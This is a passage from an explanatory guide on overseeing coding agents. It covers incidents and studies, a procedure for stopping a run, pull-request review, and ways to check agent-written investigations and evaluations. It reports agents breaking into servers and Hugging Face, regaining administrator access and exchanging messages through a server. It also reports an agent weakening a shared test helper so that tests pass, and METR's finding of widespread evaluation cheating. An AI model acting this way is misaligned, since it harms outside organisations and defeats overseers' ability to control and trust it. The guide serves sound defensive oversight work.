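| OpenAI agents take control of an internal server | June 26 | Alert on June 27; full compromise recognised on July 5 | One day to the alert, nine to recognising the compromise |
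| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | Seven to nine days |
| OpenAI model accesses non-public Medicare statistics in Australia | June 18 | August | Six to eleven weeks |
| Anthropic models breach outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations | From April | By July 30, when Anthropic disclosed it | Up to four months |

The agents that broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, were trying to solve a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's technical report traces the incident to the server in the first row, which supplied software packages to the company's research systems. Agents in an evaluation took administrator control of the server on June 26. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders linked the activity to the evaluation. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

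The agents carried on until the server failed late on July 4. The next day, responders discovered how far the agents had got, took the server offline and revoked their credentials. The evaluations resumed on July 7. By July 8, agents had found another way onto the internet, and three days later they began breaking into Hugging Face.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. OpenAI made the connection on July 20, only after another internal alert on July 19 and a match between credentials that both companies had found. It published its account of the long-running model the same day.

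OpenAI ran the evaluations involved in the Hugging Face incident without the automatic review it uses in its products, so the incident doesn't tell us whether the new trajectory monitor works. When OpenAI later ran that review on some of the recorded trajectories, the review flagged many of the dangerous actions.

OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, analysed the incident independently, but OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of the June warning therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

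OpenAI discovered the Australian case while reviewing training incidents after the Hugging Face break-in. Its model had accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system, though OpenAI said the model had not accessed personal health records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the company told the government on September 10, 12 weeks after the event, by emailing a publicly available address. OpenAI is now reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and may find more cases.

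Manifold Security, an AI security company, has collected 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators hadn't intended. The median time from the first action to public disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026). A team can't use this median to estimate how quickly it would discover a problem of its own, because companies may know about an incident well before they disclose it, and the list leaves out incidents that nobody noticed or reported. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, which makes it harder for other teams to learn from them.

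### Stopping a run

OpenAI had an alert within a day of the June compromise, but no one stopped the evaluation. The billing team decides in advance what should stop its run: a change outside the listed files, an attempt to reach a blocked address, or 90 minutes without a finished item. Any of the six engineers can pause the agent without asking the others. When they do, they follow this procedure:

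1. Pause the agent and everything it has started. Stop the harness from calling the model, freeze the sandbox and disconnect it from the network. Turn off automatic restarts and scheduled jobs, or the harness may treat the pause as a crash and start a new session.
2. Revoke every credential the agent could have read, as well as the ones the team gave it.
3. Copy the log and the sandbox's files to a place the agent can't reach, before anyone repairs or deletes anything.
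4. Find the effects outside the sandbox, such as pushed branches, messages, uploads, new accounts and changes to other systems. Tell the people affected.
5. Resume the run, roll it back or abandon it.

Revoking credentials may not be enough if the agent has created new ways in. On July 19, agents in a separate OpenAI evaluation found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. OpenAI also needed time to find everything that was running. Its teams had reported all work with the model family shut down by July 23, but they found another version still in use on July 29.

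Some of an agent's effects on the outside world are permanent. OpenAI quickly closed the public pull request that its long-running model had opened, but other participants in the benchmark had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7.

A team should also tell people early. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the Australian inquiry that the company had learnt it was better to inform people "even with partial information". The billing team keeps a list next to the procedure with the names and phone numbers of the people who run the payments code and the live database.

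The choice at the end depends on how much the team knows:

| Decision | When it makes sense |
| --- | --- |
| Resume | The alert was false, or a limit blocked the action and the team understands why the agent tried it |
| Roll back | The team can identify a point before the trouble began, and the work up to that point passes its checks |
| Abandon | The team can't establish what the agent did, or can't close the gap it used |

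Fixing the weakness an agent used may not stop it from looking for another. OpenAI blocked the known weaknesses in its package server before resuming on July 7. But the people leading the response hadn't realised that the agents were exchanging messages through the server, and the agents soon found a new way to do that.

A rollback should include the progress file as well as the code. Anthropic warns that an instruction an attacker plants in saved files will load again each time the agent starts. The agent's own mistaken notes would reload in the same way.

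Suppose the progress alarm wakes the billing engineer at 00:42. The log shows that since finishing item 6, the agent has tried three times to look up old refunds in the company's live database. The network rules blocked every attempt. She pauses the run, revokes the branch token and copies the log. The repository's hosting site shows no push since 23:12, and the agent had no credentials for anything else.

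The first six items still pass their checks, so she rolls back to that commit. The brief already included an instruction to leave a file alone if the agent couldn't reproduce the old dates, and she doubts that repeating it would help. She takes refunds.py out of this run, issues a new token and starts a fresh session. She leaves the old sandbox frozen until morning because she doesn't know where the agent found the database's address.

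## Reviewing an agent's pull request

At eight in the morning, the billing team finds the agent's pull request, which changes 1,200 lines and passes all the tests. The engineer whom the alarm woke at 00:42 steered the run during the night, so she may see in the code what she expects to see. She asks a colleague to review the pull request.

The agent kept working until the tests passed, so the passing result mostly shows that the run finished. The reviewer still has to check whether the tests test the right things and whether the code does what the team asked for.

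### The order of a review

A reviewer who starts with the first changed file may read hundreds of routine lines before reaching one that matters. It is better to begin with checks that are quick, or that affect how far the reviewer can trust the rest:

1. Compare the change with the brief before reading the agent's own description. A reviewer who reads the description first can easily end up checking the code against what the agent says it did, instead of what the team wanted.
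2. Check that the change stays in scope. This means going through the list of changed files, and also the alerts and blocked actions from the run, which the changed lines don't show.
3. Read changes to tests, CI settings, dependencies and permissions before any other code. Tests and CI settings determine what a green result means, while dependencies and permissions determine what the new code can bring in or reach.
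4. Run the acceptance criteria independently, in a clean copy, with the tests and scripts from the main branch. The agent's own output comes from an environment that the agent could change.
5. Read the risky code closely and skim the repetitive parts. In a billing service, the risky code is whatever decides an amount or a date.
6. Ask whether the change should exist. Someone has to maintain even correct code. A search for duplicate work takes a minute and can come at the start, but it's easier to judge whether code is worth keeping after reading it.
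7. Record who gave the agent the task, who reviewed the result and who approved the merge, so that the team knows whom to ask about the change later.

This order comes from practice rather than experiment, though research on GitHub pull requests supports several of the steps.

### What the AIDev dataset can show

Most of that research uses the collection described in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026). It contains 932,791 pull requests from five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) in 116,211 GitHub repositories. Researchers usually work with a subset of 33,596 pull requests, for which the collection also includes comments, reviews and commits. These come from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars each, which GitHub users give to bookmark projects they like.

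The pull requests are old by the standards of coding agents. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) dates those in the smaller set from December 24, 2024 to July 30, 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones that wrote them. Codex alone wrote 65% of the set. A few projects can also dominate a sample. A single repository supplied 39.3% of the 19,403 pull requests that *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) drew on.

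The projects are also public, and many accept work from strangers. A company whose own engineers write the briefs may see different problems. AIDev is therefore better for learning what reviewers object to than for estimating how often a current agent fails in a private codebase.

Most of the studies count a pull request as successful if someone merged it, which is a weak measure of code quality. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) found that maintainers had merged 71.48% of the smaller set, including 82.59% of Codex's pull requests and 43.04% of Copilot's. These two rates aren't directly comparable, because Copilot opens pull requests from its own bot account as it works, while Codex's appear under the account of the developer who launched it, who may have discarded the worst attempts before anyone else saw them.

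The person who merges an agent's pull request is often the person who submitted it. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) found that the submitter's account had merged 77.51% of the merged agent pull requests, compared with 57.63% of the human ones. Someone else may still have read the code, but many agent pull requests get no human review. A merge also can't show how the code behaves afterwards.

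### Which pull requests maintainers merge

Ehsani and colleagues compared merged and unmerged pull requests by size, CI results and review activity. Each failed CI check was associated with about 15% lower odds of a merge (the chance of a merge divided by the chance of no merge). A pull request with the average 71% chance of a merge would have about a 68% chance with one failed check and 61% with three. Some of this correlation may arise because pull requests for hard tasks both fail more checks and get rejected more often.

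Larger changes also merged less often, though the difference was modest. In a random pair of one merged and one unmerged pull request, the unmerged one would be larger a little under 60% of the time. In the statistical model, which also accounted for failed checks, 1,000 extra lines lowered the odds of merging by only about 0.3%. But the model assumed that every extra line has the same effect, which is a poor fit for changes that range from a few lines to many thousands.

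The stronger argument for small changes is that people can review them. One maintainer in the sample wrote, "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs". *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) compared rejected pull requests from agents and humans, and found excessive size as a reason for rejection only among those from agents.

Merge rates also varied by the kind of task. Maintainers merged 84% of documentation changes, 64% of bug fixes and 55% of changes meant to make software faster. Reviewers can judge documentation by reading it, but they need measurements to check whether a change makes software faster.

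### Why they reject the others

A rejection often has little to do with the code. Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 rejected pull requests, and 562 were still available to read. Of these, 228 had closed without any meaningful human involvement, 142 duplicated other work, and 99 failed the build or the tests. The researchers gave incorrect or incomplete code as the main reason for only 34.

In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) started from 11,048 closed pull requests in repositories with at least 500 stars. They removed those that only bots had reviewed and read 717 of the rest, 353 rejected and 364 merged. Two people classified each one.

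| Outcome | What the researchers found | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rejected | A clear failure by the agent, such as failing tests | 35.7% |
| Rejected | A reason in the workflow, such as a duplicate or inactivity | 31.2% |
| Rejected | No visible reason | 33.1% |
| Merged | A reviewer gave feedback that the agent acted on, or fixed the code directly | 15.4% |
| Merged | No visible feedback or repair | 79.1% |
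| Merged | Unclear | 5.5% |

The 15.4% probably underestimates how much help the agents needed, because GitHub doesn't show what a developer corrected before opening the pull request. Of the 56 cases of visible help, 54 involved Copilot and Devin, which work publicly under their own accounts. Codex had only one case in 167 merges.

Two papers report very different outcomes for agents' bug fixes, although fixes ought to be easier to judge, since a fix either repairs the fault or doesn't. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) reported that maintainers had rejected 1,497 of 3,225 fixes (46.41%). *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) found that only 26.1% of fixes in the same dataset had closed without a merge.

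Both figures are correct. Abujadallah and colleagues left out Codex, because they couldn't tell what it had contributed to each fix, and they counted only closed pull requests. Alam and colleagues included Codex and counted the pull requests that were still open. Their totals are detailed enough to work out the rate for every combination:

| | Closed pull requests only | Open ones counted too |
| --- | --- | --- |
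| Without Codex | 46.4% | 39.7% |
| With Codex | 28.6% | 26.1% |

The choice of agents therefore matters more than how open pull requests are counted. Comparisons between agents and people need the same caution. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), reviewers accepted 83.8% of agent pull requests and 91.0% of human ones, excluding any that were still open.

Abujadallah and colleagues then read 306 of the rejected fixes. They found no clear reason for 151 of the rejections and sorted the reasons for the rest into 14 types. The most common were inactivity (53 cases), agent failures such as lost sessions (23), failed CI (21), replacement by another pull request (18) and incorrect fixes (17).

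Alam and colleagues read 326 unmerged fixes and found 12 reasons they weren't merged. Another pull request had already solved the problem in 22.1% of cases, tests failed in 18.1%, and the fix was wrong or incomplete in 15.3%. Only 4.0% were closed without an explanation, perhaps because the researchers also looked for one in linked issues and pull requests. By contrast, *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* found no clear feedback for 67.9% of its rejected pull requests.

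Because there are so many duplicates, reviewers have good reason to search for existing work before reading any code. The missing explanations are also a problem, because if nobody writes down why a change failed, whoever writes the next brief may ask for the same thing in the same way.

### Whether the evidence fits the change

Peralta and colleagues report that when reviewers stepped in before a merge, they commonly dealt with missing tests, CI settings and the project's own conventions rather than the main function of the code. This gives some support for reading tests and settings first. It doesn't show that these faults were the most serious, since they may also be easier to spot.

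A change can include tests that have nothing to do with its risks. Dautovi and Wu (2026), in *VeeReview*, tried to measure whether the evidence in a pull request fits the work. They paired 1,454 agent pull requests from AIDev with human ones from the same 741 repositories, opened within 90 days of each other and as similar in size as possible. A language model then judged three kinds of evidence, and a fixed rule that looked for test files judged a fourth. The percentages cover only the pull requests where that kind of evidence was relevant:

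| Work in the pull request | Evidence it should have | Missing, agents | Missing, people | Judged by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A stated requirement | Proof that the change meets it | 64.8% | 74.0% | Model |
| New behaviour of the whole system | An end-to-end test | 56.8% | 70.1% | Model |
| A changed connection between parts | An integration test | 61.2% | 64.5% | Model |
| Changed logic inside one part | A unit test | 42.3% | 48.4% | Rule |

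Dautovi and Wu predicted that agents would lack evidence more often than people. Agents lacked it less often in all four rows, although the difference in the third row could be due to chance.

The agents' advantage may come from how they present their work. Their pull requests linked to an issue more often than the human ones (29.7% against 11.6%) and changed test files more often (32.5% against 23.7%). After Dautovi and Wu adjusted for these differences and for size, the fixed rule, which ignores the description, showed no clear difference between agents and people. The model still rated the agents higher, possibly because of their tidy descriptions.

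The measurement also failed a test that Dautovi and Wu had set in advance, which required 80% agreement with human labels on 25 pull requests. Agreement was between 4% and 60%, depending on the kind of evidence. The two labellers barely agreed with each other. When the researchers reran the tool on the same pull requests, a quarter of its verdicts changed.

So the study can't show whether agents or people check their work better. It does show that a written account of the evidence can be unreliable. The model wrote 77 times that a pull request had added no test, but in 21 of those cases the pull request contained a test file. A reviewer should open the tests and see what they check rather than rely on anyone's description of them.

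### Code outside the change

Some problems don't appear in the changed lines because the agent has missed something that already exists elsewhere. In one project, an agent changed a file and the reviewer's whole comment was "Use rootedParentOf util function." That function was in a file the pull request hadn't touched.

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) measured how often reviewers refer to existing code outside the change. A program took the names of functions and files from 92,042 review comments on agent pull requests in 2,034 repositories and looked them up in the code as it stood before each change. In 6.5% of the comments, at least one name belonged to existing code outside the change. About 1% of the comments matched by coincidence when the program looked up the same names in unrelated repositories of similar size. The true share is probably higher, because the program found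 fewer than half of such references in a sample that models and people checked.

These comments were more common in larger repositories. The odds rose by 35% for every tenfold increase in the number of code files, with a 95% confidence interval from 15% to 59%. Most of the rise occurred below about 3,000 code files.

Comments on human pull requests in the same repositories followed almost the same pattern. Farrag's main comparison found a slightly steeper rise for agents, but the difference disappeared in some other versions of the analysis. The rise for agents could come from their seeing only part of a large codebase and missing code they could reuse. A simpler explanation, which also fits the human pull requests, is that a large repository contains more code for reviewers to point to. The pull requests run up to September 2026, so Farrag's study includes recent agents, unlike most of the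 AIDev studies.

The reviewer has to know or search the surrounding code, whether a person or an agent wrote the change. For each new function in the pull request, it's worth searching the repository for one that already does the same job.

### Sending it back, repairing it or closing it

A reviewer should send a change back when they can describe the fault and name a check that will confirm the fix. The agent can then do most of the remaining work. The reviewer has to read the result again, so a vague comment like "dates look wrong, please fix" will probably take more time than it saves.

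Fixing the code directly makes sense when the fix is shorter than the comment that would explain it, as with a wrong name or a missing line in a settings file. In half of the 56 merges where Peralta and colleagues saw reviewers help, the reviewers had committed changes themselves. A reviewer who does this becomes a co-author, so someone else should approve anything beyond a trivial fix.

The team should close the pull request if another change has solved the problem, if the whole approach is wrong, or if nobody can work out what the code does. Starting a fresh run with a better brief often takes less work than fixing a bad attempt. Whoever closes the pull request should explain why in one sentence.

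Long exchanges with an agent may be a bad sign. Yoshioka and colleagues found that each extra reviewer comment raised the odds of a merge by 2.7% for human pull requests and lowered them by 2.8% for agent ones. Ehsani and colleagues found no clear effect of comments on agent pull requests, so the evidence is mixed. They did find nine rejections in which the agent had misunderstood or failed to follow reviewers' instructions, sometimes after several rounds. The billing team allows two rounds, after which an engineer either repairs the code or closes the pull request.

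### Reviewing the date-library change

The colleague begins with the brief, which listed 40 files. The agent has changed 39 of them, because the engineer took refunds.py out of the run. The pull request also changes the instruction file, the dependency list and some test files, but not the payments code. The log shows the three blocked attempts to reach the live database, which the agent didn't mention in its description. Another engineer is already tracing where the agent found the database's address.

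He then sorts the 1,200 lines into four parts, so that he can give each the attention it needs:

| Part | Lines | How he reads it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests and test helpers | 180 | Every line, first |
| Dependency list and instruction file | 20 | Every line |
| Code that calculates dates | 280 | Every line, with the old version beside it |
| Routine replacements of one library call with another | 720 | A search for anything that breaks the pattern, then a sample |

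The new tests look sensible, but the agent has also changed helpers.py, a file of functions that the existing tests share. One of these functions, same_date(), used to check that two dates were identical. It now also accepts dates that are one day apart, which weakens 31 existing tests without changing a line in any of them. The brief required permission to edit an existing test, so the harness should have blocked this change, but it blocked edits only to files whose names began with "test_".

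The 20 lines in the second part are fine. The agent has added the new library and kept the old one, which refunds.py still needs.

Next he runs the acceptance criteria in a clean copy, with the original helpers.py from the main branch. One test now fails because a payment reminder goes out a day late. The comparison script still finds no changed dates because it checks only invoices, not reminders.

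In the date calculation code, he stops at a line in renewals.py that gets today's date in UTC, the international standard time. The old code used the customer's time zone. At 8 p.m. on January 31 in New York, it is already 1 a.m. on February 1 in UTC. A New York customer who renews then should get a due date of February 28, but the new code gives March 1 when he tests it.

No test covers this case, and the comparison script missed it too. When the engineers removed customers' details from last year's invoices, they also removed the time zones, so the script ran both the old and the new code in UTC. He also remembers that the service already has a function for finding a customer's local date. It is in accounts.py, which isn't on the list of 40 files, so the agent may never have opened it.

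The change should clearly exist, since the old library no longer gets security fixes. But the service will go on using that library until someone deals with refunds.py, so he opens a separate task for it and puts the engineer's name on it. He restores the time zones in the invoice file and then writes his comment:

```text
Not ready to merge. Two faults to fix, then please split this up.

1. tests/helpers.py: same_date() now accepts dates one day apart.
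   Maya will restore the original. The reminder test will then
   fail: for an invoice due March 28, the reminder goes out on
   March 26 and should go out on March 25. Fix reminders.py, not
   the test.

2. renewals.py: today's date comes from UTC. It must come from the
   customer's time zone. Call local_date() in accounts.py; do not
   edit that file or write a new function.
   Add this test: New York customer, renews January 31 at 8 p.m.
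   Expected due date: February 28. Current result: March 1.
   Check the other listed files for the same mistake.

3. Resubmit as four pull requests, in this order:
   a. dependency list and instruction file
   b. new tests, which must pass on the old code
   c. code that calculates dates
   d. routine replacements
   All tests must pass after each one.

The task is finished when all tests pass with the original helpers.py and the comparison script finds no changed dates in the new invoice file, which includes time zones. The refunds.py file should stay on the old library.

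Task given by: Maya. Reviewed by: Tom. Merge approval: Tom.
```

Tom could have repaired the reminder himself in a few minutes, but he sends everything back because the time-zone mistake may occur in other files, and the agent can search all 39 while he does something else. The order of the four pull requests also lets him run the new tests on the old code. If they pass, they describe how the service works today, and the agent can't have written them to fit its own mistakes.

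The review has taken an hour and a quarter, most of it on the first 480 lines. By then the agent's branch token has expired, so Maya issues a new one. She also restores the original helpers.py and adds it to the files the harness protects, so the agent can't weaken it again.

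## Checking investigations and evaluations done by agents

While Tom reviews the pull request, another engineer, Lena, is trying to find out where the overnight agent got the live database's address. She gives a second agent the log, a copy of the frozen sandbox and the question. Twenty minutes later, the second agent returns a clear one-page report. It concludes that the address came from example.env, a sample settings file in the repository, and recommends deleting the address from that file.

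The file does contain the address, but the log shows that the overnight agent never opened it. Just before the agent first tried to connect, it printed the top of last year's invoice file, where a header line names the server the team exported the data from. If Lena had followed the recommendation, the next agent could have found the address in the same place.

### Why a report is harder to check than code

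Tom could test the renewal code by giving it a date and checking the result. Lena has no such test for the claim that an address came from a particular file. She has to judge the claim using evidence chosen by the agent that made it.

Good writing doesn't help her much, because a model can explain a wrong conclusion as clearly as a right one. The report's statements about example.env were all true except the most important one. A report can also leave things out. It may describe one search out of 30, while a pull request shows every line the agent changed. The second agent's search had found the address in both files, but the agent mentioned only the file that looked more like a place to keep addresses.

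All of this can happen without an agent deceiving anyone. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that agents doing research on AI safety could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Researchers would then believe they had solved a problem when they hadn't, which is worse than knowing they had failed.

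### What to ask for

Lena could have avoided much of the trouble by asking for more than a conclusion:

| What the agent should return | In Lena's investigation | What it helps her catch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The question as it understood it | "Which file contains the address?" | She had asked where the overnight agent first saw it |
| Commands and their raw output | The full search results from the log and the sandbox | The second file, which the agent left out |
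| What it tried that failed | A search of the log for "example.env", with no results | A conclusion that ignores a failed search |
| Evidence against the conclusion | No record that the overnight agent opened the settings file | An explanation that fits only some of the facts |
| A script that reproduces the key result | A script that lists every appearance of the address in the log, in order of time | A result that nobody can repeat |

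Raw output matters because a summary already contains someone's interpretation. METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had published in February and judged that the evidence didn't adequately support the company's conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to how Anthropic had summarised its evidence. It also thought a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions.

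### Five checks, in order of cost

Lena can start with the cheapest check and stop as soon as one fails:

1. Rerun the key result. This takes minutes if the agent has supplied a script, and another agent can do it. CORE-Bench, a test in which models rerun the code and data behind published papers, has become too easy for the best of them. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had mastered the test 15 months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. A successful rerun confirms that the code produces the stated result, but the code may still answer the wrong question.
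2. Trace a few claims to the logs. Lena should pick the claims that the conclusion depends on, plus one or two at random, and find the output behind each. This is the check that exposed the mistake about example.env.
3. Include a case with a known answer. Lena could also ask where the overnight agent found the package registry's address, which she knows was in the brief. In an evaluation, she could mix in answers that people have already graded, some right and some wrong, without telling the agent which they are.
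4. Have a separate agent try to refute the finding. It should get the report and the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning, and look for another explanation that fits the facts.
5. Have an expert judge the conclusion. This costs the most, because the expert has to know the subject well enough to see what is missing.

### Two research papers that failed the last check

In the trial of open-ended AI research mentioned earlier, most of the checks that take less effort would not have been enough. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took its two questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other asked for a way to detect when the data given to a model that works on tables has changed in character. The agents couldn't look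 up the answers online because the papers weren't yet public, and the researchers who wrote the papers graded the results as they would a conference submission.

Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw and had $3,000 to spend on the model, extra credit for renting processors, and access to the open web. The researchers extended the original five-day deadline by one day. They also fixed a bug in OpenClaw and asked for a more readable rewrite of each paper. Otherwise the agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code to reproduce every result.

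The papers would presumably have passed a rerun. They might also have passed a comparison with the logs, because Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. In five cases a subagent had invented or misreported a result, but the main agent had instructions to double-check its subagents' work and caught all five.

The original authors still scored the papers two and one out of six, a "Reject" and a "Strong Reject". They objected that the agents had relied on hand-picked or artificial data and drawn conclusions that the evidence didn't support. In the second paper, the agent tried a few ways of detecting changed data from a model's internal signals. When these failed, it concluded that no internal signal would work, which reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap". Both reviewers also found the writing hard to follow.

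The agents settled on an approach too early. The one working on personas planned about 42 hours of exploration but chose its method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The authors still thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled their own early approaches, and found a few minor results interesting.

The agents could also consult an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper and a review form. It never accepted a draft in 15 rounds. Its final review of the second paper made much the same point as Nguyen, that six failed statistics don't prove that nothing would work. But it usually gave a "Weak Reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright, and it listed the fatal flaws among many small ones. The agents gave too much weight to a more lenient outside tool. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the AI reviewer saw only bad papers,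 so nobody can tell whether it recognised bad work or would have rejected everything. Adding one good paper would have begun to show which was true.

The trial can't show how often agents fail at research, because it covered only two papers and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Agents might do better on questions that need less creativity, and the reviewers may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Some members of the core research team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which they disclose as a possible bias. The agents also had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had found no answer, which may have pushed them towards negative results.

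Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. That agent found a better source of real data but made many of the same mistakes, and it spent its $3,000 in just over two days. The failures therefore probably didn't come from OpenClaw alone.

### Ten problems with a score

Opus 4.8 did much better on research where a program could score each attempt. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) describe agents that look for ways to train bad behaviour out of small language models. The study, by researchers from Anthropic, its fellows programme and UC Berkeley, covered ten kinds of failure, including deception, agreeing with users who are wrong, and making claims that a source doesn't support. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each attempt trained the model for about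 30 minutes.

For each benchmark, the scoring program calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that improves from 60% to 80% closes half of the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the program combined the shares of the gap closed on each with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n shares together and takes the nth root. Suppose a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third. Its ordinary average is 53%, but its geometric mean is zero, so an agent couldn't get a good score by improving only the easy benchmarks. The program also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

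The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one benchmark for each failure completely hidden. The top-scoring methods beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced the bad behaviour in nearly all the simulated conversations in the final test.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On all seven, the agents found a method that scored higher than the best human idea, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

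Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers submitted their ideas without seeing a score and couldn't revise them, while the agents could learn from every attempt. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for damage, so the agents had little to beat.

The agents' figure is also the highest score among about 150 methods, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually inflated by luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and random variation gave each score a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high on average. Whoever receives such a result should have the winning method scored again on new data before believing the number.

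In another precaution that suits ordinary investigations, Chen and colleagues made the agent write a short paper describing its method and reasons before each training run. The harness then froze the text so the agent couldn't change its explanation to fit the result, and a second model checked that the description matched the code. A monitor still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. The researchers didn't report a method from any of those 39 attempts.

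The results apply to failures that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues suggest having people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine what the agents find.

### When a high score doesn't mean the task was done

Every automatic scorer checks something simpler than the task. For example, a program may check whether a file contains the right number when the task was to calculate it. An agent that gets the number some other way earns the same score. If the agent's training rewarded high scores, it may have learned to pursue the score directly, even if it didn't set out to cheat.

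In June 2026 this made it impossible for METR (2026) to say how capable OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model raises its score by exploiting a fault in the test environment or by using a method that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts:

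| How METR counts cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is equal to nearly seven working weeks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out.

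A smaller example shows where the gap comes from. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, solves four properly, fails three and cheats on three. Its success rate is 40% if we count the cheating as failure, 70% if we count it as success, and 57% (four out of seven) if we leave those tasks out. The lowest figure is right only if the agent couldn't have solved any of the three tasks properly, and the highest only if it could have solved all three. Leaving them out treats them as typical, but in METR's case this removed all the data for several of the long tasks that were most informative about the model.

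METR considers none of its three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI, and judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

An agent that runs an evaluation may return a single number and not mention this choice. The brief should require the agent to report how many attempts broke the rules, how it counted them, and what the result would be under the other two counting rules. If the answer changes with the counting rule, the evaluation hasn't settled the question. Someone should also read a few of the best-scoring runs, since people tend to look for problems in the failures.

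### Models that rate their own developer's work

Many tasks have no scoring program, so developers ask a model to grade the answers. A model can grade thousands of them overnight, but adding a second model doesn't necessarily provide an independent check. If two graders each get 10% of answers wrong and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be wrong on only 1%. If they make the same mistakes, they will both be wrong on 10%, and their perfect agreement will make the grades look reliable.

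Anthropic's R&D Automation Index has this weakness. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company used its own models to rate how much of its AI research and development is done by AI. The models based their ratings on Slack messages and other internal records. They used a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where humans are not involved. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude had reached that level in 26% of the work by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

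Claude was therefore rating work it had helped to do, for the company that sells it. If it overrates its own contribution, the 26% is too high. The rise since February is more trustworthy than the 26% itself, because a constant bias would affect both months. But the bias may have changed, for example if agents wrote more of the internal records in August than in February, and their descriptions of their own work could then have made the rise look steeper. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

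Outside reviewers can help if they see the underlying evidence. Anthropic plans to give several organisations access to its internal data so that they can monitor figures like these. METR had already spent about 11 weeks studying the company's data and interviewing staff. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR warned that the speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Agents have done best on such tasks in other studies too.

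Readers can't check most of that work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's independence makes the estimate more credible than Anthropic's own index, but outsiders still can't trace its main claims to the data.

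### How many grades to recheck

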